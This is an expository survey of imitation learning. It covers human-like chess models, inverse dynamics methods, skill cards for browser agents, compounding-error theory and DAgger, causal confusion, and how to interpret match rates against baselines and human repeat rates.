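*Maia-2* shows the drawback of that approach. The original model for 1100-rated players matched 51.5% of moves in the weakest of three test groups but 45.9% in the strongest. Maia-2, a single model that takes ratings as input, matched 51.7% and 53.9%. Its predictions also change more smoothly with skill. In 27% of a sample of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the separate models. With those models, a player could appear to understand a position at 1300, blunder at 1400 and understand it again at 1500, which makes them hard to use for teaching.

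Monroe and colleagues also re-sampled the Lichess games so that 22 rating bands appeared about equally often. Re-sampling would change whose choices a pooled model reproduced. Because Maia-3 receives the players' ratings as input, its ideal fit for a 1500-rated player is the same with or without re-sampling. The extra games from rare ratings mainly bring it closer to the ideal fit for very weak and very strong players.

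A small version of Maia-3 matched 54.0% of moves when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the previous seven. Giving it 31 earlier positions brought no further improvement. The gain was largest for weak players, and Monroe and colleagues think the likely reason is that the history reveals something about who is playing.

A rating still describes a group of players, so researchers have tried giving each player a separate embedding. Earlier work further trained the original Maia on one person's games, but this improved accuracy only for people with at least 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have that many. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games with Maia4All, which they describe in *Learning to Imitate with Less*.

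Researchers first trained Maia-2 further on a varied set of players with long histories, giving each player an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. For a new player, they started from the embedding of a similar player in that set and adjusted only that embedding. Twenty games were enough for this adjustment, though too few to retrain the network. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. This small gain suggests that most of what remains unpredictable in chess comes from something other than stable differences between people of similar strength, at least as far as 20 games can reveal them.

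Conditioning a chess model on a high rating doesn't guarantee strong play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* found that every model without look-ahead search, including those conditioned on rating, did worse against people as its opponents got stronger. Adding an adaptive search to Allie reduced the average gap between its strength and its opponents' to 49 rating points.

### Predicting the next state first

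People may choose different actions because they have different immediate goals, which neither a rating nor a name reveals. Predictive inverse dynamics models (PIDMs) address this by predicting where the person is heading before predicting the action. An inverse dynamics model needs the screen that follows the action, which a running policy doesn't have yet. A PIDM therefore uses a state predictor to supply a plausible next screen, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the action that leads to it.

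In the beam example, the state predictor might supply a drawing with the support on the left. The inverse dynamics model then outputs 2 metres, even if it trained on squared error. Schäfer and colleagues, a team from Microsoft Research, prove that with a perfect state predictor the expected squared error falls by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s' \mid s}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid s, s']\big)\Big] \;\ge\; 0$$

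where *s′* is the future state. This is the part of the variation in people's actions that their next state explains. For the beam it is 9, which is the whole of the error that remained when the model chose 5 metres.

Real state predictors make mistakes, which cause errors in the inverse dynamics model's output. The method beats behaviour cloning when this added error is smaller than Δ. A state predictor trained on squared error could also reintroduce the averaging, by predicting a drawing with a faint support on each side. In simple two-dimensional navigation tasks, the Microsoft team avoided this with a predictor that found the most similar state in the demonstrations and returned the recorded state that followed it.

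The team tested the method on four of these tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. On average, behaviour cloning needed about 3 times as many demonstrations to reach the same performance, ranging from 1.3 to 5 times depending on the task and the target. The predicted gains were largest near the goals, where people's actions varied most.

A harder test used *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial 3D video game. The model's only input was video, and it had to complete a 36-second route with 11 milestones. The state predictor was even cruder, returning the frame from the same moment in one randomly chosen demonstration. Behaviour cloning still needed 66% more demonstrations than the PIDM to reach an 80% success rate. With 15 demonstrations, the PIDM succeeded about 85% of the time and behaviour cloning about 60%, according to Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics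 Models*.

These results come from one route in one game and four simple navigation tasks, and they measure task success rather than resemblance to the players. The theory also assumes both methods output a single action and train on squared error. Some of the savings may therefore come from fixing the averaging problem, which a mixture or diffusion output would also fix. Schäfer and colleagues expect the advantage to hold for richer outputs and cite earlier studies in which PIDMs beat behaviour cloning with diffusion models.

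Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, instead argue that inverse dynamics models need less data because the relationship they learn is simpler and less random than a policy. They also show that, in a limiting case, predicting the next state and labelling video with inferred actions lead to the same policy. That would mean PIDMs and the video-labelling method need less data for the same reason.

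### Turning browser traces into written instructions

Some methods use demonstrations without training a policy on them. Adang and colleagues' robot controller stores recorded demonstrations and, while running, blends the ones that best match its recent history to predict the next action. It can use new demonstrations within seconds, and an engineer can trace each action back to the recordings used to predict it.

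Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) do something similar for web browsing in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, but they turn the recordings into text. Their system, BrowserBC, starts with traces of people completing tasks in a browser. Each trace contains the instruction, what was on the page, what the person did and how the page responded. The team argues that copying the clicks directly is brittle because a button's position and its code can change at any time.

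BrowserBC first removes misclicks and idle time and divides each trace into meaningful steps. A language model then writes a "skill card" describing the procedure, when it applies, how to tell whether it worked and what to do if it fails. For example, a card for producing a sales report in an online shop's admin pages covers setting the date range, grouping by month and including only completed orders. The system merges compatible cards and keeps conflicting ones separate. When an AI agent gets a new task, BrowserBC adds the relevant cards to its prompt, and the agent works out the clicks from the live page.

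With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the cards raised the success rate from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 tasks from WebArena-Hard, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, and from 32.9% to 68.4% on ClawBench, which has 152 tasks on live websites. They also cut the average number of steps on WebArena-Hard from 31.2 to 22.7. When the agent had to follow the cards even where the page contradicted them, its success rate on WebArena-Hard was 77.5%. In a small desktop study, the cards raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 17 out of 30.

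The gains are weak evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar tasks. The WebArena-Hard cards came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks as the test. On ClawBench, each test case received a card matched to it or its domain, and the model that wrote the cards could use the benchmark's evaluation rubric. The team removed answers from the cards, but a procedure written with access to the rubric is still a considerable advantage.

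It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the human traces. The paper gives no count of them. In a test on 30 tasks, Sonnet and a second model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, wrote cards from identical traces. Sonnet's cards improved two agents by 24 and 20 percentage points, while Qwen's barely helped. Much of the gain may come from the knowledge of the model writing the cards. A comparison with cards written without traces would help settle this.

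BrowserBC is behaviour cloning only in a loose sense. It does not train weights or minimise a loss on human actions, so it has no mechanism to make the agent choose each route as often as people do.

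## What happens when the model acts on its own predictions

A held-out test includes only situations that a demonstrator reached. When the model acts on its own, its actions affect which situations it faces next, and a small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstrator reached. The match rate doesn't measure how the model will behave there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, where they trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The trained policy often walked Mario right up to an obstacle, where he got stuck. More demonstrations did not help, because none of them showed how to get over an obstacle from that close.

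### How the cost of a mistake grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derive an upper limit on how much worse the model can do than the demonstrator when it acts on its own predictions. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let *ε<sub>t</sub>* be how often the model would act differently from the demonstrator at step *t* of the demonstrator's runs, and let *ε* be the average over all steps.

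Until the model first departs from the demonstrator, it faces exactly the situations that the demonstrator would have faced. The chance that the first departure comes at step *t* is therefore at most *ε<sub>t</sub>*. Anything may happen after that, but the extra cost cannot exceed 1 for each of the *T* − *t* + 1 steps that are left. Adding this up over all the steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

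where *J* is the expected total cost and π* is the demonstrator's policy.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the extra cost would be *Tε*, or 0.1. The match rate is 99.9% in both cases.

Real tasks can come close to this limit. For example, if a model continues an alternating sequence of 0s and 1s by looking at its own last output, one slip puts every later output out of step until another slip reverses it. For this case, a formula from Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues quote gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

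The bound is useless at lower match rates. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most any policy could incur. Maia-3 differs from the human on far more than 1% of moves, yet it plays sensible chess because most of its mismatches are moves that another player might have made. How well a model plays depends on how often a mismatch leads to a situation it can't handle, which the match rate doesn't measure.

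### ALVINN's shifted roads

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the self-driving system ALVINN, saw the problem early. His paper *ALVINN* describes a first version trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct steering. He wanted to train it on a human driver instead, but warned that the network would also need to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake, which a good driver rarely demonstrates.

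Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, the software calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

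Pomerleau also kept a buffer of 200 training images, so that a long straight stretch would not make the network worse at steering through bends. Each new image replaced an old one with a similar steering direction. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could follow the road at 20, the van's top speed.

This works because geometry gives the correct steering for a van that is a metre off course. No similar calculation shows what an accounts clerk would do after paying the wrong supplier, so someone has to ask her.

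### DAgger: asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues turned that idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's records by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the policy and log the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and retrain on everything collected so far.
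5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can take over at random steps, which stops a poor policy from filling the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that satisfies

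$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where *ε<sub>N</sub>* is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over *N* rounds, and *O*(1) is a term that does not grow with *T*. The proof starts with the demonstrator in control throughout and hands over one step at a time to the model. Each of the *T* handovers adds at most *u* times the chance that the two disagree.

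If a mistake costs at most 2 to put right, a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.001 has an extra cost of at most 0.2, plus the constant. If a mistake is permanent, *u* can be 100, which brings the 0.2 back up to 10. DAgger can teach a car to return to its lane, but it helps little with mistakes that can't be undone, such as driving off a cliff. The error rate may also be higher than in ordinary cloning, because the model has to learn the right action in more kinds of situations.

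The team tested DAgger with a human demonstrator in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from the person's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps didn't help because they were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of training, DAgger's policy never fell off. The improvement was smaller in a handwriting task, where the model's previous prediction was only a small part of its input. Accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

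Each round of kart racing needed about 1,000 steering answers, or 15,000 over 15 rounds. The demonstrator would take 50 minutes to give that many at the game's rate of five a second. A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each answer would take 125 hours. Answers given this way may also be less reliable, because it is hard to say how far you would turn the wheel while the model is driving.

### When long tasks carry no extra penalty

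Most teams never go back to the demonstrator for more data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this may hurt performance less than the quadratic bound suggests.

The bound *T*²*ε* is *T* multiplied by *Tε*, which limits the chance of making any mistake during a run. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly, for cloning with the usual log loss. The reasoning is simplest when training picks from a list of deterministic policies. A policy that departs from the demonstrator at one or more steps in 1% of runs has only a 0.004% chance of agreeing with all of 1,000 recorded runs (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Training would almost certainly reject it, whether the runs had 20 steps or 2,000.

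Allowing for the number of policies on the list, |Π|, they show that with probability 1 − *δ* the model's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of recorded runs and *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn. Take a job that earns 1 if the model finishes it and 0 otherwise. With a million possible policies, 1,000 recorded runs and *δ* = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, however many steps the job takes. If every step can earn up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the shortfall can grow in proportion to *T*, but not to *T*².

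This result depends on conditions that records of human work tend not to meet. One is that the model must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. It cannot do this for a clerk whose decisions depend on phone calls that nobody logged. If even the best policy available to the model makes mistakes at some fixed rate per step, the quadratic penalty can return.

The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as almost all models in use do. Training a separate policy for each step brings the penalty back.

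The formula also assumes that the demonstrator never varies. If the demonstrator varies, as people do, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, and the number of recorded runs needed can again grow with *T*². Foster and colleagues show that this number grows only in proportion to *T* if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

They also prove that, under the conditions for their main result, no method can improve on plain cloning for every class of policies, even if it can question the demonstrator. DAgger can still help with particular problems. In one example they construct, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second action can repair any mistake in the first, so a model that can ask questions only has to learn the repair.

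Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between model and demonstrator did not grow with the length of the task, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy. However, the demonstrators were neural networks, and each model had the same design as the network it copied, so it could certainly represent the demonstrator's policy. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about human records, for which this condition of the theory is the most doubtful.

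### Why continuous actions can be worse

Both analyses depend on the model usually taking exactly the demonstrator's action. A model can do this when it is choosing between paying an invoice and querying it. But a model that outputs a steering angle may come within a hundredth of a degree of the driver's and still almost never match it exactly, so by this standard its error rate is nearly 100%.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can then grow exponentially, even in systems where the effect of any nudge dies away quickly, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. For any smooth, deterministic policy trained on the demonstrations, there is a case where the error in use after *T* steps is at least about 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> times the error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling.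 An error of 1 millimetre that grows by 5% a step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each has its own demonstrator, whose actions keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. Any smooth policy that imitates them makes errors grow in at least one system. This result covers every training method that uses only the recordings, so changing the loss function would not help.

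Changing the type of policy can help. In the team's simulation, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and carrying out four or eight planned actions before observing again did better still. Diffusion models are popular because they can represent several ways of doing a task, but this simulation had only one correct way, so their advantage here must come from something else.

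Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted images achieved. But if the system itself is unstable, in some cases no method can prevent errors from growing exponentially using recordings alone.

These are worst cases, and they do not show that exponential growth is common. The walking task that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but its results did not get worse with length.

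### Learning to brake from the brake light

A model can also go wrong because it has learned the wrong cue for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model whose camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. It drives badly on the road, while the same network drives well with the dashboard covered.

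Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames out of every 200. A model that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame is wrong in only two of those 200 frames, when the driver starts braking and when she stops. Its match rate is 99%, against 90% for a majority baseline that never predicts braking. But when the model is driving, the light comes on only if the model brakes, so if the light is off at the start, the model never brakes.

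*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains the correlation as confounding, in which a hazard on the road causes the driver to brake and the light to come on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the latching problem, because the model latches on to its own recent behaviour.

Giving a model its recent history can have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving models in the game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

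| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with history predicted human driving better but drove much worse. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the other measures show the same pattern. Giving Maia-3 earlier positions also improved its match rate, but the results in this table are a reason not to assume that this gain carries over to play.

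Pomerleau had encountered both forms of the problem. The first ALVINN took as input its own previous output on whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The correct answer rarely changes between images, so the network could have learned just to repeat its last output. He prevented this by giving that input random values early in training. A later network learned to steer by a ditch on the right of a dirt road, and swerved from side to side when he tested it in the opposite direction.

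De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by experiment. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act as many different policies, including one that ignores the brake light. Then they either let these policies act and compare the rewards, or ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. If a driver would not brake on an empty road with the light on, the light is not the reason for braking. In their tests, asking the demonstrator in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger.

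### Checks to run before relying on the model

In a closed-loop trial, the model's actions determine its next input, as they will in use. The invoice model, for example, could run in a copy of the accounts system in which no money moves. The runs should be as long as the real task, and there should be enough of them to catch rare mistakes. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistake, so the chance of seeing no mistakes at all is 14% with 20 runs and below 1% with 50.

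A policy that does nothing is a useful comparison, since doing nothing eventually beat every trained policy in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues. If the aim is to resemble people, the team should also compare the model's logs with human ones, since longer samples make differences easier for a discriminator to find.

A recovery test starts the model in a bad position, such as with a van a metre off centre or a payment form with the wrong amount entered. The team records how often the model recovers and how many steps it takes. They can give people the same starting positions to see how much recovery to expect. They can also check whether the model responds to an input that shouldn't matter, for example by switching on the brake light when the road is empty.

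The team should plot the average error at each step of the task. A flat line means the total error grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the line climbs steadily, mistakes are accumulating and the total grows with the square of the length. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a short trial can easily miss it. An error that grows by 5% a step is only 2.7 times its original size after 20 steps, but more than 130 times after 100.

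## Measuring how often the model matches the human

A closed-loop trial shows whether a model can handle the results of its own actions. Researchers measure how closely its choices match people's by using held-out records, which show what the person did in each situation. They can compare that action with the model's choice, or look at the probabilities the model gave to all the options.

### One decision and four models

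Consider again the chess position in which 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. If *p*(*a*) is the share of players who choose move *a*, and the model chooses it with probability π(*a*), the expected match rate is

$$M = \sum_a p(a)\,\pi(a)$$

This is a weighted average of 60%, 30% and 10%, so it can't exceed 60%, and it reaches 60% only if the model always plays A. No model that sees only the position can score 100%, however much data it trains on.

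Chess researchers usually compare the human's move with the model's most probable move, even if the model samples its moves when it plays. The table gives both versions of the match rate for four models, along with their log loss.

| Probabilities for A / B / C | Match rate of top choice | Match rate when sampling | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 60% | 60% | infinite |
| 78% / 20% / 2% | 60% | 53% | 1.02 |
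| 60% / 30% / 10% | 60% | 46% | 0.90 |
| 40% / 35% / 25% | 60% | 37% | 1.00 |

All four models have A as their top choice, so they all get the same score on the usual match rate. The sampled match rate gives them different scores, but the highest goes to the model that always chooses A. Only the log loss gives the best score to the model that has the players' frequencies right.

Log-likelihood is the log loss with its sign reversed. Unlike the top-choice match rate, it accounts for how much probability the model gave to B and C, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it. A model that gives A 98% and the other moves 1% each has a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the 1.10 it would get by treating the three moves as equally likely. Its top choice still matches 60% of players.

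Log loss also has no fixed scale. A loss of 0.90 is the best possible for this position, but guessing at random between two options gives a loss of 0.69. Log loss is useful for comparing models on the same records, but it means little across different tasks.

A model is calibrated if people take the actions it rates at 30% about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, researchers group predictions by probability and count how often people took the predicted action in each group. Calibration can depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it samples. Near zero, the model always takes its most probable action. Setting the 60/30/10 model's temperature to 0.5 produces the 78/20/2 model, which fails the check because it is overconfident. Changing the temperature doesn't change which action is most probable, so it can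 improve or worsen calibration without affecting the usual match rate.

Calibration is a weak test by itself. If clerks pay 70% of invoices, query 20% and reject 10%, a model that assigns those probabilities to every invoice without reading it is perfectly calibrated.

All of these measures also score one decision at a time, so they would not reveal that a model of two clerks switches between their policies from one invoice to the next.

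### The majority baseline and the repeat rate

A match rate of 60% is the best possible result in the A/B/C position, but it would be a poor result for a yes-or-no decision that goes the same way 90% of the time. To interpret a match rate, a reader needs to know what a trivial guess would score and how consistent the people are.

The majority baseline is the match rate of a model that always predicts the most common action. It matters most when one action is rare, as resigning is in chess. If players resign in one position out of 100, a model that never resigns matches them 99% of the time. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that its model, Allie, resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. At that resignation rate, Allie would match players 99.8% of the time. The overall match rate makes the improvement look small,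 although it is more than three-quarters of the gain possible over never resigning. The paper avoids this problem by reporting the two percentages separately. The 71% match rate that one model achieved on fund managers' trades also needs a majority baseline.

The repeat rate, which is how often people give the same answer when they face the same situation again, shows how consistent they are. It isn't exactly the highest score a model could get.

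If every player picks at random each time, with a 60% chance of A, 30% of B and 10% of C, a player repeats an earlier choice only 46% of the time. A model that always plays A matches 60% of choices, 14 points above the repeat rate. If instead 60% of players always choose A, 30% always choose B and 10% always choose C, the repeat rate is 100%, but a model with no information to tell the players apart can match at most 60% of choices.

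There is a general relationship between the two numbers. Let *r* be the repeat rate and *m* the best match rate possible for a model that knows each person's probabilities. If a person's two answers are independent, and the probabilities stay the same in between, then

$$r \;\le\; m \;\le\; \sqrt{r}$$

The repeat rate *r* for one person and one question is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ*p*(*a*)². This sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is the best match rate *m*. The sum also includes *m*², so *m* can't exceed √*r*. For players who pick at random, *r* is 46%, so *m* must lie between 46% and 68%, and its actual value is 60%. People who remember their first answer and repeat it break the assumption of independence, which makes the repeat rate too high.

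### Predicting 1,052 people's survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, measured the repeat rate by giving participants the same surveys and tests twice, two weeks apart. An AI interviewer first spoke to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, and took several other tests.

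To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person. The measurement is the same as in behaviour cloning, although they didn't train the model on anyone's answers. The simulations matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first rate by the second for each person and reported an average "normalised accuracy" of 0.85. Simulations that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

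In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interview questions. They also tested simulations that received a participant's other survey answers along with the interview, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' responses. The last two columns below are calculated from the revision's match rates.

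| Source of the answers | Match rate | Divided by repeat rate | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the repeat rate makes the simulations look better than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no knowledge of any individual, yet it scores 75% on that scale. The last column instead shows how much of the gap between this majority baseline and the repeat rate each method closes. A two-hour interview closes half of it, which is still impressive but much less than the 87% it scores when divided by the repeat rate.

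The repeat rate in this study is probably a demanding standard. On 108 of 131 comparable questions, participants were more consistent over two weeks than respondents in an earlier study were over several years. If participants' two answers were independent, the best possible match rate would be between 79.5% and 89%, so a model that matched their answers as often as they repeated them might still have room to improve.

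High accuracy for individuals doesn't guarantee a realistic population. If a model gives each person's single most likely answer, unusual answers become too rare, just as B and C disappear when a model always plays A. In the revised study, simulations based only on demographics produced 70% of the spread in the participants' answers. Adding the interview and survey answers raised this to 87%. Too little spread can also make experimental effects look larger, because researchers often divide an effect by the spread of the answers. Across five experiments, the interview-and-survey simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9.

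Five economic games gave an even clearer example. Participants decided how much money to share, entrust to others or keep, and Park and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, and guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. None of the prompted simulations clearly beat that guess. The fine-tuned model did, with an error of 0.24, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. A single prediction can beat the mean because the median minimises average distance, and the two may be far apart. The model with the lowest error had therefore learned very little about how people differ.

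The team also checked whether the simulations reflected the specific people they were meant to model, by comparing them with a simulation given no information about the person. On the survey questions, simulations based on demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with the no-information simulation 75% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the no-information simulation 64% of the time. This check takes little work and would be worth adding to any study that claims to model individuals.

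Three members of Park's team have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards.

#### When a near miss earns partial credit

Other studies of simulated individuals, which researchers call digital twins, use an accuracy score that resembles a match rate but gives partial credit for close answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. For questions with numerical answers, accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares twins from this dataset with their human counterparts in 19 studies, gives the example of a person who answers 5 on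 a scale from 1 to 7 and a twin who answers 6. The accuracy is 0.833, whereas the match rate would be 0.

When participants in *Twin-2K-500* answered the same questions again, they matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.72% over 17 tasks. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins reached 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human figure. The 71.7% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because trivial guesses also earn partial credit. For example, if people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, someone who answered 4 to everything would score 71.4%. This is not the dataset's actual baseline, since it also includes yes-or-no questions and its numerical answers aren't evenly spread.

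The twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* argues that scores like these don't show how many human answers a study could do without. The number depends on what the study is estimating. A pollster who needs an average can tolerate errors that cancel out, but a psychologist comparing two groups needs twins that get the difference right.

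### Chess: 884,049 positions

Chess has the most thorough match-rate tests, partly because researchers have agreed on a shared test set. Allie's developers took about 18,000 blitz games from Lichess in 2022. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. They sampled games roughly evenly across 100-point rating bands so that average players would not dominate. They then removed the first five moves of each game and moves played with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which left 884,049 positions.

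| Model | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest main version | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, nearest rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |

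These results come from Monroe and colleagues, who took the figures for GPT-3.5 and the original Maia from the Allie paper. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, so chance in the choice of positions does not explain the differences. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, read the games as text. It matched human moves more often than Maia-2 did, even though, as far as Allie's developers knew, nobody had explicitly trained it to play chess.

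Some of the progress comes from using earlier moves, since Maia-2 is given only the current position. But this history added only 1.4 points to the smallest main version of Maia-3. Without history, that version still beats Maia-2 by 2 points, with less than a quarter as many parameters. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found a larger effect in the original Maia, where including the previous six moves by each player added about 3 points.

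#### What to compare 57.1% with

The majority baseline and the repeat rate are both hard to measure in chess. The vast majority of positions from real games occur only once (Maia Chess, *Introducing Maia*, 2020), so there is usually no record of what other players did in the same position or what the same player did on another day. Picking a legal move at random is a much weaker baseline, which would match the human around 5% of the time with about 20 legal moves.

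Conventional chess engines are a tougher comparison. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, give match rates of around 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish, against up to 53% for Maia. In the original study, the strongest version of each engine predicted human moves best, with Leela's strongest version matching 46.0% and its weakest at most 26.3%, so the engines' lower rates aren't due to their being too strong.

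Playing well helps a chess engine match human moves because people often find the good move. But training an engine only to win doesn't teach it which mistakes people are likely to make. Even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured for free, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time.

The upper limit on match rates is less certain. Monroe and colleagues suspect that weak and average players' inconsistency keeps their match rates at around 50%. But match rates for these players could also stop rising with model size because all the models lack the same information.

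Models of individual players suggest that some information is missing. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* describes early experiments in which further training on one person's games produced match rates of up to 65%. For players with at least 10,000 games, the average gain was over 4 points. Some of what looks random across a group of similar players therefore comes from the stable habits of individuals.

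A gain of a few points can also be enough to identify a player. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 400 players, then tested all the models on ten games by one player. The model with the highest match rate was that player's own 86% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. With 100 games, it was the right model 98% of the time. Each extra match is weak evidence of who is playing, but the evidence adds up over hundreds of moves.

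Researchers could settle much of this by measuring the repeat rate directly. They could show players positions from their own games a few months later, under the same time limit, and count how often they make the same move.

#### What the average hides

A single match rate combines easy and difficult predictions. Without search, Allie matched 86.9% of pawn promotions, where the player nearly always wants a queen, and 74.3% of castling moves. All the models in the original Maia study matched human moves more often when one move was clearly best. A test set with more obvious moves would therefore raise every model's score, even if no model had learned more about people.

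Results for small groups can be unreliable even when the full test set is large. The Allie set has only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, which gives a margin of error of more than 7 points. To compare skill levels, Monroe and colleagues added games by very weak and very strong players, bringing the total to 1,087,778 positions. Maia-3's advantage over the best earlier model without search was largest for strong players, at up to 5 points. Its match rate fell again for players above about 2600, and it isn't clear whether such players are less predictable or the model has learned their play less well.

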